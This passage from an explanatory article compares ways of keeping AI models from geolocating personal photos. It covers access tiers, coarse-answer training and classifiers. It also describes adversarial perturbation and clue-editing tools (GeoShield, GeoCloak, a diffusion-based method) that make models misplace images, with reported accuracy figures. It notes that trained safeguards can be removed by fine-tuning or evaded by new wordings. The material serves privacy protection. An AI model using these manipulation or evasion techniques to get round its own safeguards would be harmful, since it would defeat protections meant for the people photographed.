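Journalists are harder to serve. A freelancer may have no employer to vouch for them, and a reporter investigating a government may not want to leave identity documents and a search history with a company that the government can compel to hand them over. Approved users can also misuse their access or lose their passwords, and one compromised newsroom account would give precise answers to anyone who could use it. Military GPS receivers relied on a similar distinction between approved and unapproved users, but the organization that issued the keys also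 employed most of the people who held them.

### Changing the photo before posting it

Every method so far depends on the company that runs the model. The person who posts a photo can instead change the picture so that models misread it.

*GeoShield* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) does this with an adversarial perturbation, a pattern of tiny pixel changes that people hardly notice but that alters what a model computes from the image.

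 Liu and colleagues first ask a model to describe the photo without any geographical detail. They convert both the photo and this description into lists of numbers with the same kind of encoder, and subtract:

geographical part ≈ f(photo) − g(description).

The program then searches for pixel changes that disturb the geographical part but not the rest, giving extra weight to revealing objects such as a television tower. It has no access to the internals of GPT or Gemini, so it tunes the changes on freely available encoders and relies on those changes also working on other models.

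*GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mostly edits the location clues themselves. In one photo, a small floor sign in Khmer script, which most viewers would overlook, places the scene in Cambodia. One AI agent lists such clues and guesses the location, and another edits them or adds a perturbation. They repeat this until the guess is wrong, and undo any edit that changes the picture too much. Wu and colleagues tested the method on photos from 576 cities, excluding photos dominated by famous landmarks. The table shows how often models still named the right city. M-Attack is an older method that makes a photo look like a different one to a model.

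| Protection | All attack methods | Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 51.3% |
| M-Attack | 24.5% | 37.3% |
| GeoShield | 19.7% | 33.2% |
| GeoCloak | 9.9% | 13.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest model in the test. GeoShield cut accuracy by about half overall but by only about a third on this model, while GeoCloak cut it by roughly three-quarters in both cases. A likely reason is that a perturbation leaves the sign in the picture, where a better model can still read it, whereas an edit removes it. GeoCloak's own developers made the comparison. Newer models such as Gemini 4 may find clues that the editing agents missed.

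*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that alters images inside a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by removing noise step by step. The changes are guided by GeoCLIP, a model trained to match images with GPS coordinates. Commercial models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 then guessed locations more than 2,500 km from the true place. As a rough comparison without protection, Liu and colleagues found that four older models placed between 78% and 94% of unaltered Street View images within 2,500 km.

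Wang and colleagues also report that models placed fewer than 5% of the protected photos within a kilometre of their true locations. This is a modest result, since the four older models managed only 4.9% to 9.1% on the unaltered Street View images. The photos and models differ, so neither comparison is exact, but the method's benefit seems clearest at the level of cities and countries.

An asker can try to remove the perturbation from a protected photo by compressing the photo, blurring it slightly or having an image generator redraw it. Wang and colleagues report that their method withstands such treatment. Wu and colleagues report the same for GeoCloak, and also tested fine-tuning on protected images. These tests cover only the techniques available now. An asker can save a copy of the photo, with the protection it had when it was posted, and try again with every new model.

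These tools also produce wrong answers rather than coarse ones, so a model that places a photo 2,500 km away misleads the journalist as much as the stalker. An optional part of Wang and colleagues' method comes closer to coarsening, because it lets the user choose whether to hide the city, region or country and then redraws the relevant details.

Protecting a photo with GeoCloak costs a median of $0.32 and takes 8.3 minutes, which is reasonable for one picture but not for an album of hundreds. The user also has to give the tool the photo's true location, which goes to an outside AI company unless the user runs the models privately.

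### Comparison with trained coarsening

| Method | Casual asker | Persistent asker | Asker with an open-weight model | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained coarsening | Partial protection | Weak | Fine-tuning can remove it | None | Training, and answers at the wrong level |
| Locator, map and writer | Strong | Strong away from cell borders | None | The reply depends only on the question and the cell | No other questions about the photo |
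| Classifier | Partial | Weak against new wordings | None | None | Wrongly flagged requests |
| Access tiers | Depends on the public tier | Depends on the public tier and identity checks | None | None | Vetting, and excluded users |
| Changing the photo | Good in current tests | May fail with newer models | Some | None | Time, money and false answers |

For a service that only locates photos, the separate program is clearly better than training. It is the only method in the table that gives a guarantee, and a developer can check that guarantee by inspecting what the writer receives instead of testing thousands of prompts. The guarantee covers only the information the service adds, so an asker can still combine the cell with a friend list or an employer's address.

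A general chatbot can't use this design for every question, because some questions require a model to see the photo. Training that model to give coarse answers is still useful, and a classifier can catch some of the answers that are too precise. The developer can send plain location questions to the separate program, so that these less reliable safeguards handle only the remaining questions.

Changing the photo is the only method that gives any protection against an asker with an open-weight model. It is also the only method available to someone who doesn't trust AI companies to coarsen their models' answers, or doesn't know which model a stranger will use.
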